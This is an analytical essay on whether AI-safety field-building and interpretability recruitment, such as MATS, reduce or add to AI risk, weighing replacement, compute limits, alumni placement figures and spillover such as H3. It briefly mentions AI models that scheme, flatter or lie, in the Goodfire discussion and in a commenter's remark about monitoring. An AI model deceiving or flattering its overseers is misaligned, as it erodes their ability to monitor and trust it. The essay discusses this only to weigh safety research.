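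Hardly anyone had expected the collapse, so American mathematicians hadn't chosen their fields with this competition in mind. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare those who worked on Soviet-style topics with those who didn't, before and after 1992. They estimated that an American whose interests completely matched the Soviets' published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose interests were unrelated. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American published in that period.

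The number of research jobs barely changed. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments employed 6,008 full-time staff with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number at the leading departments fell. Young mathematicians were about 10 percentage points more likely to move if their university hired an émigré, while older ones were unaffected. Many of those who moved went to less productive institutions, and some mathematicians left research.

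Borjas and Doran found no evidence of a much bigger "mathematics pie", but their totals are uncertain enough to allow very different values of c. The evidence for substitution is therefore weaker than it looks. If adding 336 excellent mathematicians did barely raise the total, removing one should barely lower it, and c would be close to 1.

They estimated the total in two ways. The first took the careers of American mathematicians up to 1991 and projected them forward to 1999. The Americans published 607 fewer papers a year than projected, while the émigrés published 371, so each émigré paper displaced about 1.6 American ones. The second used data up to 2008 and estimated what the Americans would have published if overlap with the Soviets had made no difference. The Americans published 149 fewer papers a year than that estimate, while the émigrés published 433, so each émigré paper displaced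 only about a third of an American one. The standard errors on the two shortfalls are 190 and 167 papers. The corresponding replacement share could thus be about a third, or 1 or more.

It is also unclear which of the limits on mathematicians apply in an AI company. Universities had a nearly fixed number of posts, while the big AI companies have been expanding. But Borjas and Doran suggest that fixed posts weren't the only limit, since mathematicians also compete for space in journals and for the attention of leading figures. They compared 26 countries and found signs that competition for jobs and competition between ideas both reduced output. Researchers in an AI company compete for computers, which may limit them in the way that the number of posts limited mathematicians.

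The Soviet case also involves researchers arriving, whereas the physicist would be absent. Borjas and Doran mention some earlier studies of departures, which had mixed results. Waldinger found that when leading scientists left Germany during the Nazi era, their doctoral students suffered, but the colleagues they left behind were no less productive. Azoulay, Zivin and Wang found that the co-authors of star scientists became much less productive after the star died. If capabilities research is similar, r for a senior researcher should include her effect on the people around her, since a replacement who writes equally good code may still leave her collaborators worse off. This probably matters much less for a new recruit, who takes more help than she gives.

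### When computers are the limit

The replacement share of a capabilities researcher depends on how much a company is limited by computing power rather than by research staff. If an AI company had all its present computers but only one researcher, who thought slowly, more computers would be nearly useless because he couldn't use the ones he had. Another researcher would be nearly useless if the company had all its present staff but almost no computing power. Real companies are somewhere between these extremes.

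If the physicist isn't there and nobody replaces her, her colleagues use the computers she would have used to run the next experiments on their own lists. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally good researchers and α is 0.5. Losing ten of them, or 1%, slows progress by 0.5%, which is as much as five average researchers contribute. The remaining researchers make up the other half of the loss because each has more computing power. Anything the company gains by hiring would be in addition to this.

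A value of about 0.5 is a guess, but there is some evidence for it. The companies pay a lot for good researchers, so they must think that labour still limits progress. Their researchers keep asking for more computing power, so that must be a limit too.

The history of AI might narrow this down. Since the early 2010s, the computing power available for experiments has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If the two were very poor substitutes, labour should by now be the only limit, and more computing power should be useless. More computing power evidently still helps, so it seems that researchers can use much more of it per person, and that α hasn't risen to 1.

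But perhaps the useful measure is how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of the best models, rather than its total computing power, because a trick that helps a small model may fail in a large one. If a worthwhile experiment needs 1% as much computing power as the company's largest training run, a company with ten times the computing power of that run can run 1,000 experiments. If its total and its largest run both then grow tenfold, it can still run only 1,000. On this view, computing power has stayed scarce despite the growth, and an extra researcher may have little of it to test her ideas with.

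A shortage of computing power makes some researchers easier to replace and others harder. Someone who mainly adds labor competes for the same machines as everyone else, so most of her output would exist without her. But if a researcher finds a way to get the same result with half the computing power, she has in effect given the company more machines, and others couldn't make up for her absence by using her share. The α of 0.5 would be wrong for her. This may also be part of why companies pay a few people so much while having plenty of applicants for other posts.

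If the friends have already decided that a typical capabilities career does little harm because computers are the bottleneck, they shouldn't also put a low α into c, because that would count the same limit twice.

### Capabilities research that AI systems do

By 2026, the replacement for someone who turns down a capabilities role may be an AI system. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said the same month in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful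 tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

We can't infer a replacement share from these figures, because the companies measured who does the work, while c depends on what would happen to the work if a particular person weren't there. Claude leading 26% of the work doesn't mean that Anthropic could lose 26% of its researchers without a noticeable effect, or that 26% is the most it could lose. Both companies also have an interest in appearing to be ahead.

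Still, automation could make the physicist matter less. Suppose her job on the capabilities team would have been to write and run experiments that other people designed. If she declines, the company can give those tasks to agents, which is like having an almost unlimited supply of workers at the going rate in the labour-market example. She would then be close to fully replaceable even if no other human wanted the job. As labour becomes plentiful, computers also become the tighter limit, so α falls. However, the agents need computers to run on, and the company may have to take these from its experiments.

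Automation could also make a person matter more. Suppose a researcher chooses and runs four experiments a month, and the next candidate's choices would be 80% as useful. If the company had hired that candidate instead, it would lose the equivalent of 0.8 experiments a month. If agents ran the experiments and the researcher could direct 40 a month, the loss would be equivalent to eight. Her replacement share is the same, but it applies to ten times as much research. If the company doesn't have enough computing power for 40 experiments, choosing the right ones matters even more.

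Human judgement seems to be the scarce input for now. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and the AI models that Baig and colleagues tested were mostly poor judges of safety proposals. But capabilities research may be easier to automate than safety research, because a team that wants a model to learn faster can try changes and see whether they work.

How long people keep contributing to capabilities research affects which recruits matter. In a 2026 interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Todd argued that people should take seriously the possibility that AI systems will automate AI research within a few years, based partly on conversations with researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. These researchers see the newest systems first, but they may also be unusually inclined to believe in them. If AI research is automated that soon, a student who would have joined a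 capabilities team in 2030 might have added very little there, so recruiting her into interpretability would prevent very little harm. Recruiting someone who already decides what such a team works on could prevent much more, because most of their influence on capabilities would come in the next few years.

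## Where recruits work later

Suppose the physicist takes the interpretability job and does it well for four years. By then she can run experiments on large models, navigate a company's training code, and make a good guess at why a network learned one thing rather than another. A team that trains larger models wants these skills and may offer her more money. If she accepts and spends the remaining sixteen years of a twenty-year career there, her later exit, e, is 0.8.

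Whether recruiting people into interpretability was a mistake depends on how e compares with p_C, the chance that a recruit would have done capabilities research anyway, so departures like hers don't show that it was. Suppose ten of 100 recruits end up on capabilities teams. If 20 would have done so without the programme, it has kept ten people out of capabilities research, but if only three would have, it has sent seven in. Programmes have published some figures for departures but almost nothing that would help estimate p_C.

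### Why a recruit might leave

About half of the alumni who got past the first round of a job application told MATS that the programme had helped by improving their research or technical skills, most of which are as useful on a capabilities team as on a safety team. But one alum, a former machine-learning engineer, thought they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. A few years of safety research may make someone like that less useful to a capabilities team later. This doesn't apply to the physicist, who came from outside machine learning and didn't have those skills to begin with.

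Some people may leave because they can't find a stable job in safety. In the 2024 survey, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently, which is often precarious. One alum had applied for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. The survey correctly counts independent researchers as working on safety, but they may be more likely than salaried staff to take a job at an AI company when their money runs out.

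Recruits who care less about the risk are presumably also more likely to leave. In the comments on Ryan Kidd's 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, claimed that half of the people finishing recent MATS programmes couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, disagreed, but he accepted that mentors increasingly look for people who can do machine-learning research and put less weight on whether they know the strategic arguments. Someone who had attended both an early and a recent cohort said that a few recent participants weren't particularly concerned about the risk, though most were very concerned.

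If Habryka is even partly right, exit rates from the early cohorts may not predict those of later ones. The first people to apply to a new safety programme had often been interested in the subject for years, and their number was limited. But concern about the risk isn't the only thing that could keep someone in interpretability. Another commenter cared more about whether researchers want to understand very deeply how intelligence works. Curiosity could keep such a person in the field for decades, or lead them to whichever company has the most interesting models.

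### The placement figures from MATS

The most detailed figures come from the same 2024 survey, which covers people who took part between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. They replied in early to mid 2024, so some had finished less than a year earlier. Of the 72 respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and 1.4% had one in capabilities.

That 1.4% is one person. MATS originally reported 7%, or five people, then corrected itself. Two of the five hadn't completed the programme before the winter of 2023–24, so the survey wasn't meant to cover them. Two others replied in September 2024, too late for the analysis. Including those two gives three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS says this would be misleading because it would leave out several other alumni who also replied late.

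The correction seems fair, but it matters less than the size of the sample. One person in 72 would be compatible with a true rate of about 7% even if the respondents were a random sample of a large group of alumni. They weren't, since 54% of those eligible didn't reply, and someone who has left safety research to train larger models has little reason to fill in a safety programme's survey. If 10% of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the rate among all eligible alumni would be about 6%.

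In his 2025 comments, Kidd estimated that about 2% of alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs. He also said that 80% work on AI safety, including 22% who do so at for-profit companies. (He had first written that 27% were at frontier labs, then explained that he meant 27% of the safety group, at for-profit companies of any kind.)

The third figure comes from a comment in a 2026 discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by Asya Bergal of the funder Coefficient Giving. The commenter, who referred to MATS alumni as "our alumni", wrote that the programme's long-term career data show eight of them in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If 80% are in safety, then 10% are in capabilities, five times Kidd's estimate. The commenter thought the programme's benefits would still offset its harms at a far worse ratio.

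These figures may be compatible. Kidd's 2% leaves out capabilities work at start-ups and at technology companies that don't train frontier models, which the 8:1 ratio may include. The ratio is also for people in employment, so it may exclude independent researchers. It came later, when alumni had had more time to change jobs, and it may include people who didn't answer the survey. MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where every alum worked, which is usually public, and the long-term data may have come from that search. The comment doesn't give the cohorts, the date of the data or a definition of a capabilities role, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

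The 2024 survey alone can produce very different ratios.

| Count | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey, as corrected | 56 people | 1 person | 56:1 |
| The same, without independent researchers | 35 people | 1 person | 35:1 |
| The same, with the two late replies in capabilities | 35 people | 3 people | 12:1 |
| Kidd's 2025 estimate, capabilities at frontier labs only | 80% | 2% | 40:1 |
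| 2026 comment | not given | not given | 8:1 |

Leaving out the independent researchers and adding two people accounts for most of the difference between the survey's 56:1 ratio and the 8:1 ratio. The 8:1 ratio is the more cautious choice for estimating e.

The 2025 alumni survey from MATS can't settle the matter, because its categories for safety organisations and frontier labs overlap so heavily.

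All of these figures also describe one moment, while e covers the rest of a career. Suppose 3% of the recruits still in safety leave for capabilities research each year, and none come back. A survey after one year would find 3% of them on capabilities teams. After ten years it would find 26%, and the average recruit would have spent about 14% of the decade there. So e could be fairly high even if the figure is low soon after a programme ends. But most of the people who leave may do so quickly, in which case the early figure would be close to the final one. A single survey can't distinguish these two cases.

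The closest figure for p_C is still the 21% of MATS's winter 2023–24 scholars who would otherwise have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. If half of those jobs would have been in capabilities research, p_C for that winter was about 10%, the same as the exit rate implied by 8:1, and the capabilities term would be roughly zero. The programme looks good if nearly all of the jobs would have been in capabilities research, and bad if hardly any would have been. The 21% and 8:1 figures also come from different cohorts and cover different lengths of time.

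The MATS figures don't separate interpretability alumni from the rest. In the 2024 report, an interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among people who planned to continue in research, but the report doesn't give their jobs separately. Interpretability alumni could have a higher exit rate than other alumni, because their skills are so useful to people who train models, or a lower one, because many of them enjoy the subject for its own sake.

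Bergal's essay describes the careers of two people with a background in interpretability. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. After several internships in AI safety, he joined Anthropic, found that interpretability suited him, and is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Gabriel Wu attended Redwood's interpretability bootcamp, REMIX, as a student and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Both still work on safety, at companies that train frontier models. But Bergal chose people she thought were doing high-impact work, and says she cherry-picked them to some extent, so we can't infer from their careers how many others left safety.

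### Which jobs count as capabilities research

An interpretability researcher at a frontier company might spend one month checking a model for signs of deception and the next finding out why it fails at long calculations. In the 2024 survey, alumni classified their own jobs. Those on safety teams at the big companies generally chose alignment or control, and some also chose capabilities.

Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, is at least as hard to classify. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) describes the company's hopes of testing models for scheming and flattery, tracing bad behaviour to its cause, and removing it. The company also promises richer control over training, more efficient distillation (training a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one does), and better training methods in general. The essay describes the work as making AI safer but also as "unlocking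 the full potential of artificial intelligence". Goodfire has also studied the genomics model Evo 2 in the hope of learning new biology, which isn't obviously either safety or capabilities research. Two colleagues at Goodfire could reasonably give different answers to a survey about their careers, and one person's answer could change from year to year.

By the essay's estimate, fewer than 150 people worldwide do interpretability research full-time, most of them at a few companies and universities. With so few researchers, classifying a few employers differently can change the result. Suppose 60 of 150 researchers work for companies. Counting their work as capabilities research would raise the share of the field working on capabilities by 40 percentage points.

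We can do something similar with Kidd's figures. Kidd counts 80% of alumni in safety and about 2% in capabilities at frontier labs. Someone who thinks that safety work at for-profit companies mostly helps them sell better models would count the 22% of alumni who do that work as capabilities instead. That would leave 58% in safety and 24% in capabilities, and the ratio would fall from 40:1 to about 2.4:1. This is an extreme position, since the 22% includes people who test models for dangerous behaviour, but some critics of the companies come close to it. One participant in the 2026 discussion described an even more extreme view, that making today's models behave well counts as capabilities work if the methods won't keep working in much more powerful systems. The participant used to believe this and knew others who still did.

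Most of this disagreement belongs in the formula's spillover term, k, which covers the help that interpretability gives to capabilities. If the physicist spends her career at Goodfire and most of what she discovers goes into better training methods, k is high for her and e is zero. If she stops doing interpretability and trains larger models, that is an exit. Counting her time at Goodfire as an exit and also subtracting the spillover from her work there counts the same harm twice.

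Moves inside a company are the hardest to observe. A researcher who moves from an interpretability team to a team that trains larger models may need only the agreement of two managers, and her employer and job title can stay the same, so a careful search of public profiles would miss her. One alum told MATS that they were about to join a safety team at Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", both to do useful alignment work and to gain engineering experience at a frontier lab, career capital and savings. After a few years, they could move to a capabilities team at the same company. They could also later move back, which would lower e again. The companies know how many people move each way and could publish yearly totals without naming anyone, but none seems to have done so.

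Even a recruit who never changes teams may save the company some recruiting and training effort. One commenter on Kidd's essay pointed out that a sceptic could see MATS mainly as a way of finding and training machine-learning talent for the big AI companies, paid for by safety donors who have much less money. That is more an objection to who pays than evidence of harm, unless the company would otherwise have hired fewer or worse people.

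Founders can be hard to classify too, because people can disagree about whether the founder of a particular start-up has left safety. Kidd said that about 10% of MATS alumni had founded something. He knew of about 150 organisations promoting AI safety, and only two start-ups from the safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, that make tasks and data for companies to train models on by trial and error. Habryka expected to see many more of these start-ups within a year or two and offered to bet on it. He thought most such tasks would just make models more capable, whatever their makers said about safety. Another commenter defended some of them, because a model that has learned to lie less in ordinary work is easier to monitor, and its lies are a clearer warning sign.

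### The workshop participant who went to OpenAI

Between 2018 and 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recruited people through workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). One organiser wrote in a comment on Kidd's essay that the participant they had most clearly influenced seemed uninterested in working on AI safety when they first talked, but had decided to do it by the end. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still there when the organiser wrote the comment.

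This is close to the worst outcome the formula allows for one recruit. The participant's old job had nothing to do with machine learning, so p_C may have been close to zero, while e was close to 1. The only mitigating factor is that OpenAI might have found someone else.

The organiser guessed that the workshops were net positive overall. The account is about one participant, and the organiser may remember that case best because it went so badly. But it shows why a programme can have trouble noticing its failures. An organiser might talk to someone for a weekend and change what they do for 30 years, with almost no control over what they choose. The organiser also worried that people whose minds are easiest to change quickly may be more confused than average about what would help. If so, that confusion could both raise a workshop's conversion rate and lead many of the converts into the wrong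 jobs.

Kidd replied that OpenAI had a much better reputation among people worried about AI when the workshops took place, and that some of the companies MATS alumni join now might lose theirs. People who counted a placement as a success in 2019 might therefore count it as an exit today. The 22% of alumni in safety jobs at for-profit companies are the obvious group to check again in ten years.

The evidence funders usually use would probably miss the AIRCS participant. In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed about 330 people on what had most influenced their careers, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation it funded among their top four influences. But it selected people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on reducing catastrophic risks. Some worked at AI companies, but someone who went into ordinary capabilities research because of a workshop would have had little chance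 of being surveyed. The survey may be good evidence that field-building changes careers, but it can't be used to estimate how often it changes them for the worse.

### Whether field-building is to blame for the AI companies

The MIRI account is about one engineer, but some people think concern about AI risk helped create the companies themselves. In a passage quoted in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Habryka gave this as one of his worries when he closed a shared office that Lightcone ran for the field. He thought ideas about AI alignment, and the communities around them, had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably brought powerful AI closer. He would have felt better about a world without any of the three, though he was quite uncertain.

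A participant in the 2026 discussion concluded that if those foundings count as results of field-building, then field-building has probably been strongly net negative so far, but wasn't sure that they should count. Habryka, despite his own worries, replied that this conclusion wasn't obvious. He argued that anyone who blames field-building for everything the companies have done must also credit it just as broadly. The same efforts produced a group of people with a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and others now turn to them for ideas about what to do about AI. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

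This is a good argument for counting harms and benefits consistently, but it doesn't show that the total is positive, and Habryka still found it quite plausible that the total was negative. If Anthropic's founding counts as a harm of field-building, then the interpretability research it has paid for and its training of people like Nanda count as benefits. To add these up, we would need to know how much later powerful AI would have arrived without the company, and what everyone would have done with the extra time.

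Another participant argued that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and less time for useful preparation. They also expected field-building to speed up AI much less in future than it had in the past, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk now put money and effort into AI. Kidd made a similar point about start-ups. He thought most could do little harm in an economy where so much effort already goes into advancing capabilities, though he made an exception for a new frontier company.

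That exception could matter a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one recruit in 5,000 founds a company that does as much harm as 1,000 typical capabilities careers. Before adjusting for replaceability, this adds a fifth of a capabilities career to each recruit's expected harm, twice as much as an e of 0.1 does. A survey of 72 alumni would almost certainly miss such a founder. A founder in 2026 may be much easier to replace than one in 2010, when few investors were interested. Still, the average career in a survey of a programme's alumni could look excellent even if most of the programme's effect on AI risk came from someone outside the sample.

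It is also unclear how much these foundings have to do with interpretability. On Habryka's account, the founders were motivated by a set of ideas and a community, which a programme spreads when it persuades people that powerful AI is coming and matters enormously. Hiring a physicist who is already persuaded does little to spread them.

Habryka's main worry about field-building was that some of it undoes the good done by the rest. His rough test for a programme is whether it mostly puts people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that test, two physicists with the same skills and research project could have very different prospects if one works at a non-profit and the other works near a capabilities team.

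## How much one safety researcher is worth against one capabilities researcher

Suppose a training programme sends eight people into safety research and one into capabilities research, the ratio a commenter gave for MATS alumni in 2026. Whether these nine careers lower the risk from AI depends on the exchange rate, which is the number of additional capabilities researchers who would cancel the benefit of one additional safety researcher. At a rate of 10, the eight safety researchers would offset 80 capabilities researchers, but at 0.1 they wouldn't offset even one.

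The formula for the physicist measures everything in capabilities careers, so t is the exchange rate for other safety research and s − k is the rate for interpretability. Her two friends could agree about every replacement share and later exit and still disagree about whether the result is positive or negative, because they use different rates. Someone who just compares the number of people entering each field also assumes a rate of 1.

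### The rates people have stated

In 2023 MATS wrote that one additional median scholar working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research has more easy problems left. MATS thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers, and by its estimate five would offset at most one safety researcher.

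The first reason applies to the median capabilities researcher, but people who leave safety programmes may not be typical. The workshop participant who left went to OpenAI rather than to a minor start-up that generates images. If people who leave do ten times as much to advance powerful AI as the median capabilities researcher, a rate of 10 capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls to 1.

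In a forum discussion about university groups, one participant guessed that field-building would do good even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. Another suggested a threshold of about 20, because the ratio between the two fields was already roughly 20:1 and a programme should at least not worsen it. The discussion also includes a range of 1:10 to 1:50, which is a guess at how much capabilities research the groups actually produce for each unit of safety research, not at the relative worth of the two.

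The highest figure comes from the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, where the commenter who had earlier given the 8:1 ratio put the break-even point nearer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though they didn't think 10 was crazy. They gave no reasons for the number.

Any exchange rate between safety researchers and capabilities researchers is a judgement. Nobody has measured one, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the catastrophe that safety researchers hope to prevent hasn't happened.

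Comparing medians is also a strange way to value a programme. Another participant in the 2026 discussion thought that most current alignment work is useless, as is most work in any field. If that's right, the median researcher on either side achieves almost nothing, and the ratio between two such small numbers could be almost anything. As with capabilities recruits, a funder needs the average, not the median. But the same participant thought that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the situation, so even the average value of their research might not capture the programme's value.

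### A better ratio and an earlier deadline

A common reason for choosing a high rate is that safety research is neglected. One participant in the 2026 discussion illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which looks like progress even though half of the recruits went to the wrong side. (The participant considered that split very pessimistic.)

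The figure of 1,000 is reasonable if it includes people working on policy and other non-technical problems. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that over a thousand people were working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI by 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017.

But the same arithmetic would justify some very odd programmes, such as one that trained 500 safety researchers and 4,900 capabilities researchers and so improved the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10:1 to 9.9:1. If only the ratio matters, the exchange rate is the current ratio between the two fields, and any programme that adds fewer than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher does good.

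Suppose each field has diminishing returns, so that 1% more safety researchers always cancels the effect of 1% more capabilities researchers. In the example, 1% is ten people in safety and 100 in capabilities, so one safety researcher offsets ten capabilities researchers. The ratio of the fields' sizes also matters in a simple race between safety and capabilities. If safety needs 20,000 researcher-years and capabilities needs 200,000, both finish in 20 years. After MATS adds its recruits, safety finishes in about 13 years and capabilities in about 19.

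The result of the race depends on how much work remains as well as how many people are doing it. Gooen and Shovelain proposed a test based on this in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015). In their example, a safe AGI takes another 2,000 units of research and an unsafe one takes another 200, so a project has to produce at least ten units of safety research for each unit of capabilities research it gives away. The leakage ratio, their term for the amount given away per unit of safety research, can therefore be at most 0.1. A mathematics paper with a ratio of 0.09 would help, while a rat simulation with a ratio of 0.17 would do harm despite its contribution to safety.

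If researchers in both fields produce one unit each, this test implies an exchange rate of 0.1, a hundredth of the rate that the neglectedness argument gives. The two rates also lead to different conclusions about spillover. If a safety paper contains 0.3 papers' worth of capabilities research, that spillover hardly matters at a rate of 10, but at a rate of 0.1 it does three times as much harm as the rest of the paper does good.

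Gooen and Shovelain assume that the outcome depends entirely on whether people finish safety or capabilities research first. That is too strict if researchers can study an AGI for years while it is still too weak to be dangerous. But their numbers show why a better ratio of capabilities to safety researchers might not be enough. If safety needs ten times as much work and has a tenth of the people, it takes 100 times as long as capabilities. If the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, safety still takes 70 times as long.

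Adding people to safety also helps less if some of the work has to happen in sequence. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects the argument that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He imagines that alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time for those four problems, even if it also completes the other 900 researcher-years.

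MATS's 500 capabilities recruits could be enough to cause this. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, 5% more of them bring AGI forward from 26 years to 24.8. AGI then arrives before the safety researchers finish, and everyone dies even though the ratio has improved. If computers also limit progress, so that 5% more researchers speed it up by only 2.5%, AGI arrives in 25.4 years, four months after the safety researchers finish.

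Soares says his real view is more complicated than this example, but he does think time is a key resource. He says the clearest case of work that many people could share is studying an artificial mind with good transparency tools. So on his view, it would not be worth giving up time to get more interpretability. A commenter replied that some interpretability research also has to happen in sequence, such as working out how to interpret a new kind of network. Another pointed out that Soares's examples of slow, sequential work come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers have often sped up a great deal in wartime.

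Someone who values having more time can still think that one safety researcher offsets many capabilities researchers. One commenter guessed that doubling the period between people understanding roughly how AGI will work and the arrival of strong superintelligence would be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. On this estimate, if the 500 capabilities recruits speed things up by 2.5%, they reduce the value of the future by 0.02 to 0.04%. If the 500 safety recruits increase it by 0.4%, an invented figure, each of them offsets between 11 and 22 capabilities researchers. But another commenter expected people to build superintelligence before they understood how it worked, in which case there would be no such period to lengthen.

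### Safety research that stops working

The exchange rate is much lower if safety methods that work only on today's models count as capabilities work. Such methods make those models more useful, so companies sell more of them and build larger ones. One participant in the 2026 discussion worried that companies will always use models for slightly more than current methods can make safe. If so, better methods let companies do riskier things without making anyone safer.

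In an extreme case, a company is willing to release a model if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, while everyone else would want the chance below 0.1%. The chance is currently 15%, so the company waits. Then its safety team reduces the chance to 9%, and the company releases the model. The research worked as intended, but the public is worse off than if the company had kept waiting.

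The usual reply is that temporary methods can be good enough if each one lasts until the next is ready. People could use models they have made reasonably safe to help work out how to make slightly stronger models safe, and so on. This requires safety methods to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, and probably requires companies to hold back if the methods fall behind. In the example, the same safety team would do a lot of good at a company that would have released the model at 15% anyway. So a safety researcher's value depends partly on how the employer makes decisions, which none of the stated exchange rates takes into account.

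### What H3 took from interpretability

The exchange rate for interpretability also depends on its spillover, k. People who worry about spillover often cite H3, a language model component designed partly in response to an interpretability result (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022, *Hungry Hungry Hippos*).

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with all the words before it. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, so long texts take a lot of computing power. State space models avoid this problem by keeping a running summary of the text so far. In 2022 they were worse than transformers at predicting language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to find out why.

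Anthropic researchers had recently argued that transformers learn from the text in their input largely through induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. Fu and colleagues used two simple tests based on this research. In one, the model reads a string of letters containing a special symbol, and when the symbol appears again, it must recall the letter that followed it the first time. In the other, it reads pairs of letters and numbers and must give the number paired with a particular letter.

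Small transformers scored 100% on both tests. Two existing kinds of state space model scored 36% and 7% on the first, where guessing would score 5%, and 86% and 78% on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models were bad at remembering what had followed a particular event and at comparing words that were far apart, so they built a layer called H3 to do both. One part of it keeps a short memory of recent words, another can store information for the rest of the text, and the layer multiplies their outputs with the current input to make comparisons. H3 scored 100% on the first test and 99.8% on the second.

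It also did better on ordinary text. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, for models with about 125 million parameters.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Older state space models | 24.9 and 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Older state space model with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

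The interpretability result on induction heads seems to have helped Fu and colleagues close most of the gap between state space models and transformers. But the version of H3 that beat the transformer also contained two layers of attention, and an older design with the same addition did nearly as well, so the induction heads result explains little of that win. Fu and colleagues also wrote a new algorithm, unrelated to interpretability, to run these models efficiently on existing chips. It helped them train mixed models of up to 2.7 billion parameters that could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

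Defenders of interpretability replied that no advance of this kind had reached the leading models. Researchers constantly propose new structures for neural networks, and nearly all of them stop helping once the networks are large enough. Attention is one of the few exceptions.

That reply is somewhat weaker now. Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, and Albert Gu adapted its structure in a later design called Mamba, and companies including Nvidia and IBM have released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. These are not the most capable models, and the companies that make the most capable ones rarely publish their designs. Mamba also depends on many ideas besides induction heads. So H3 is a real case of spillover, but we can't tell whether it brought powerful AI closer by a week or not at all.

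We can learn little about k from a few failures. Suppose one in 200 ideas inspired by interpretability makes training twice as efficient and the rest do nothing. The first 30 ideas we tried would probably all fail, even though the average spillover would be large.

### The dispute over Chris Olah's influence

Interpretability researchers might also help capabilities by teaching people how to think about neural networks. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research, has written some of the best-known explanations of how neural networks work. Some safety researchers think he has shaped how a huge number of people understand deep learning, and that this must have led to better decisions about capabilities. They compare him to the author of a good linear algebra textbook that many of the best researchers learned from, even though nobody can name the advance it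 made possible.

Others are unconvinced, because lecturers might assign Olah's articles for being interesting and well presented, just as they teach proofs that engineers never use. Much of his early work was about networks that process images, and the sceptics doubt that it improved even those networks. One sceptic thought his article on backpropagation, the method by which networks learn from errors, was useful to engineers but replaceable, since a Stanford course had a similar explanation.

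Two of the participants discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's interpretability articles would be among the ten things good machine-learning engineers mentioned most if asked for the ten best things to read. The sceptic was willing to bet against it at even odds and thought the true odds were about 4:1 against, or about a 20% chance. The other participant wanted odds of 2:1 before betting on Olah, so they weren't confident that the chance was above 50%. The two disagreed less than their argument would lead a reader to think.

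Nobody seems to have run the survey, and it wouldn't settle much. Engineers might recommend articles about fixing broken code even if their best ideas came from elsewhere. The survey also wouldn't show what they would have learned if Olah had written nothing. Safety researchers read the same articles, so even a large influence on how people think would raise s as well as k.

### Whether safety and capabilities benefit in proportion

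One interpretability researcher argued that the lack of spillover so far isn't reassuring, because it only shows that interpretability isn't very good yet. He thought making advanced AI safe would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Anyone who could do that could probably build much better models. On this view, understanding a network helps about equally with making it safe and making it powerful.

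If k is always some fixed fraction λ of s, the value of an interpretability career is

s − k = s(1 − λ)

Progress in interpretability then makes the net effect larger but never changes its sign, and the field's record so far provides little evidence about λ. Someone who says that interpretability has produced no important capabilities advances also has to consider whether it has produced any important safety advances.

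Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and improving a model is usually easier than making it safe, so capabilities researchers may find a use for a new insight first. This is a reason to expect a high λ, but the same facts can also support a low one. Capabilities researchers already know many ways to improve a model, so one more may not help them much, while safety researchers have so few ways to check what a model is aiming at that a single good one could matter enormously.

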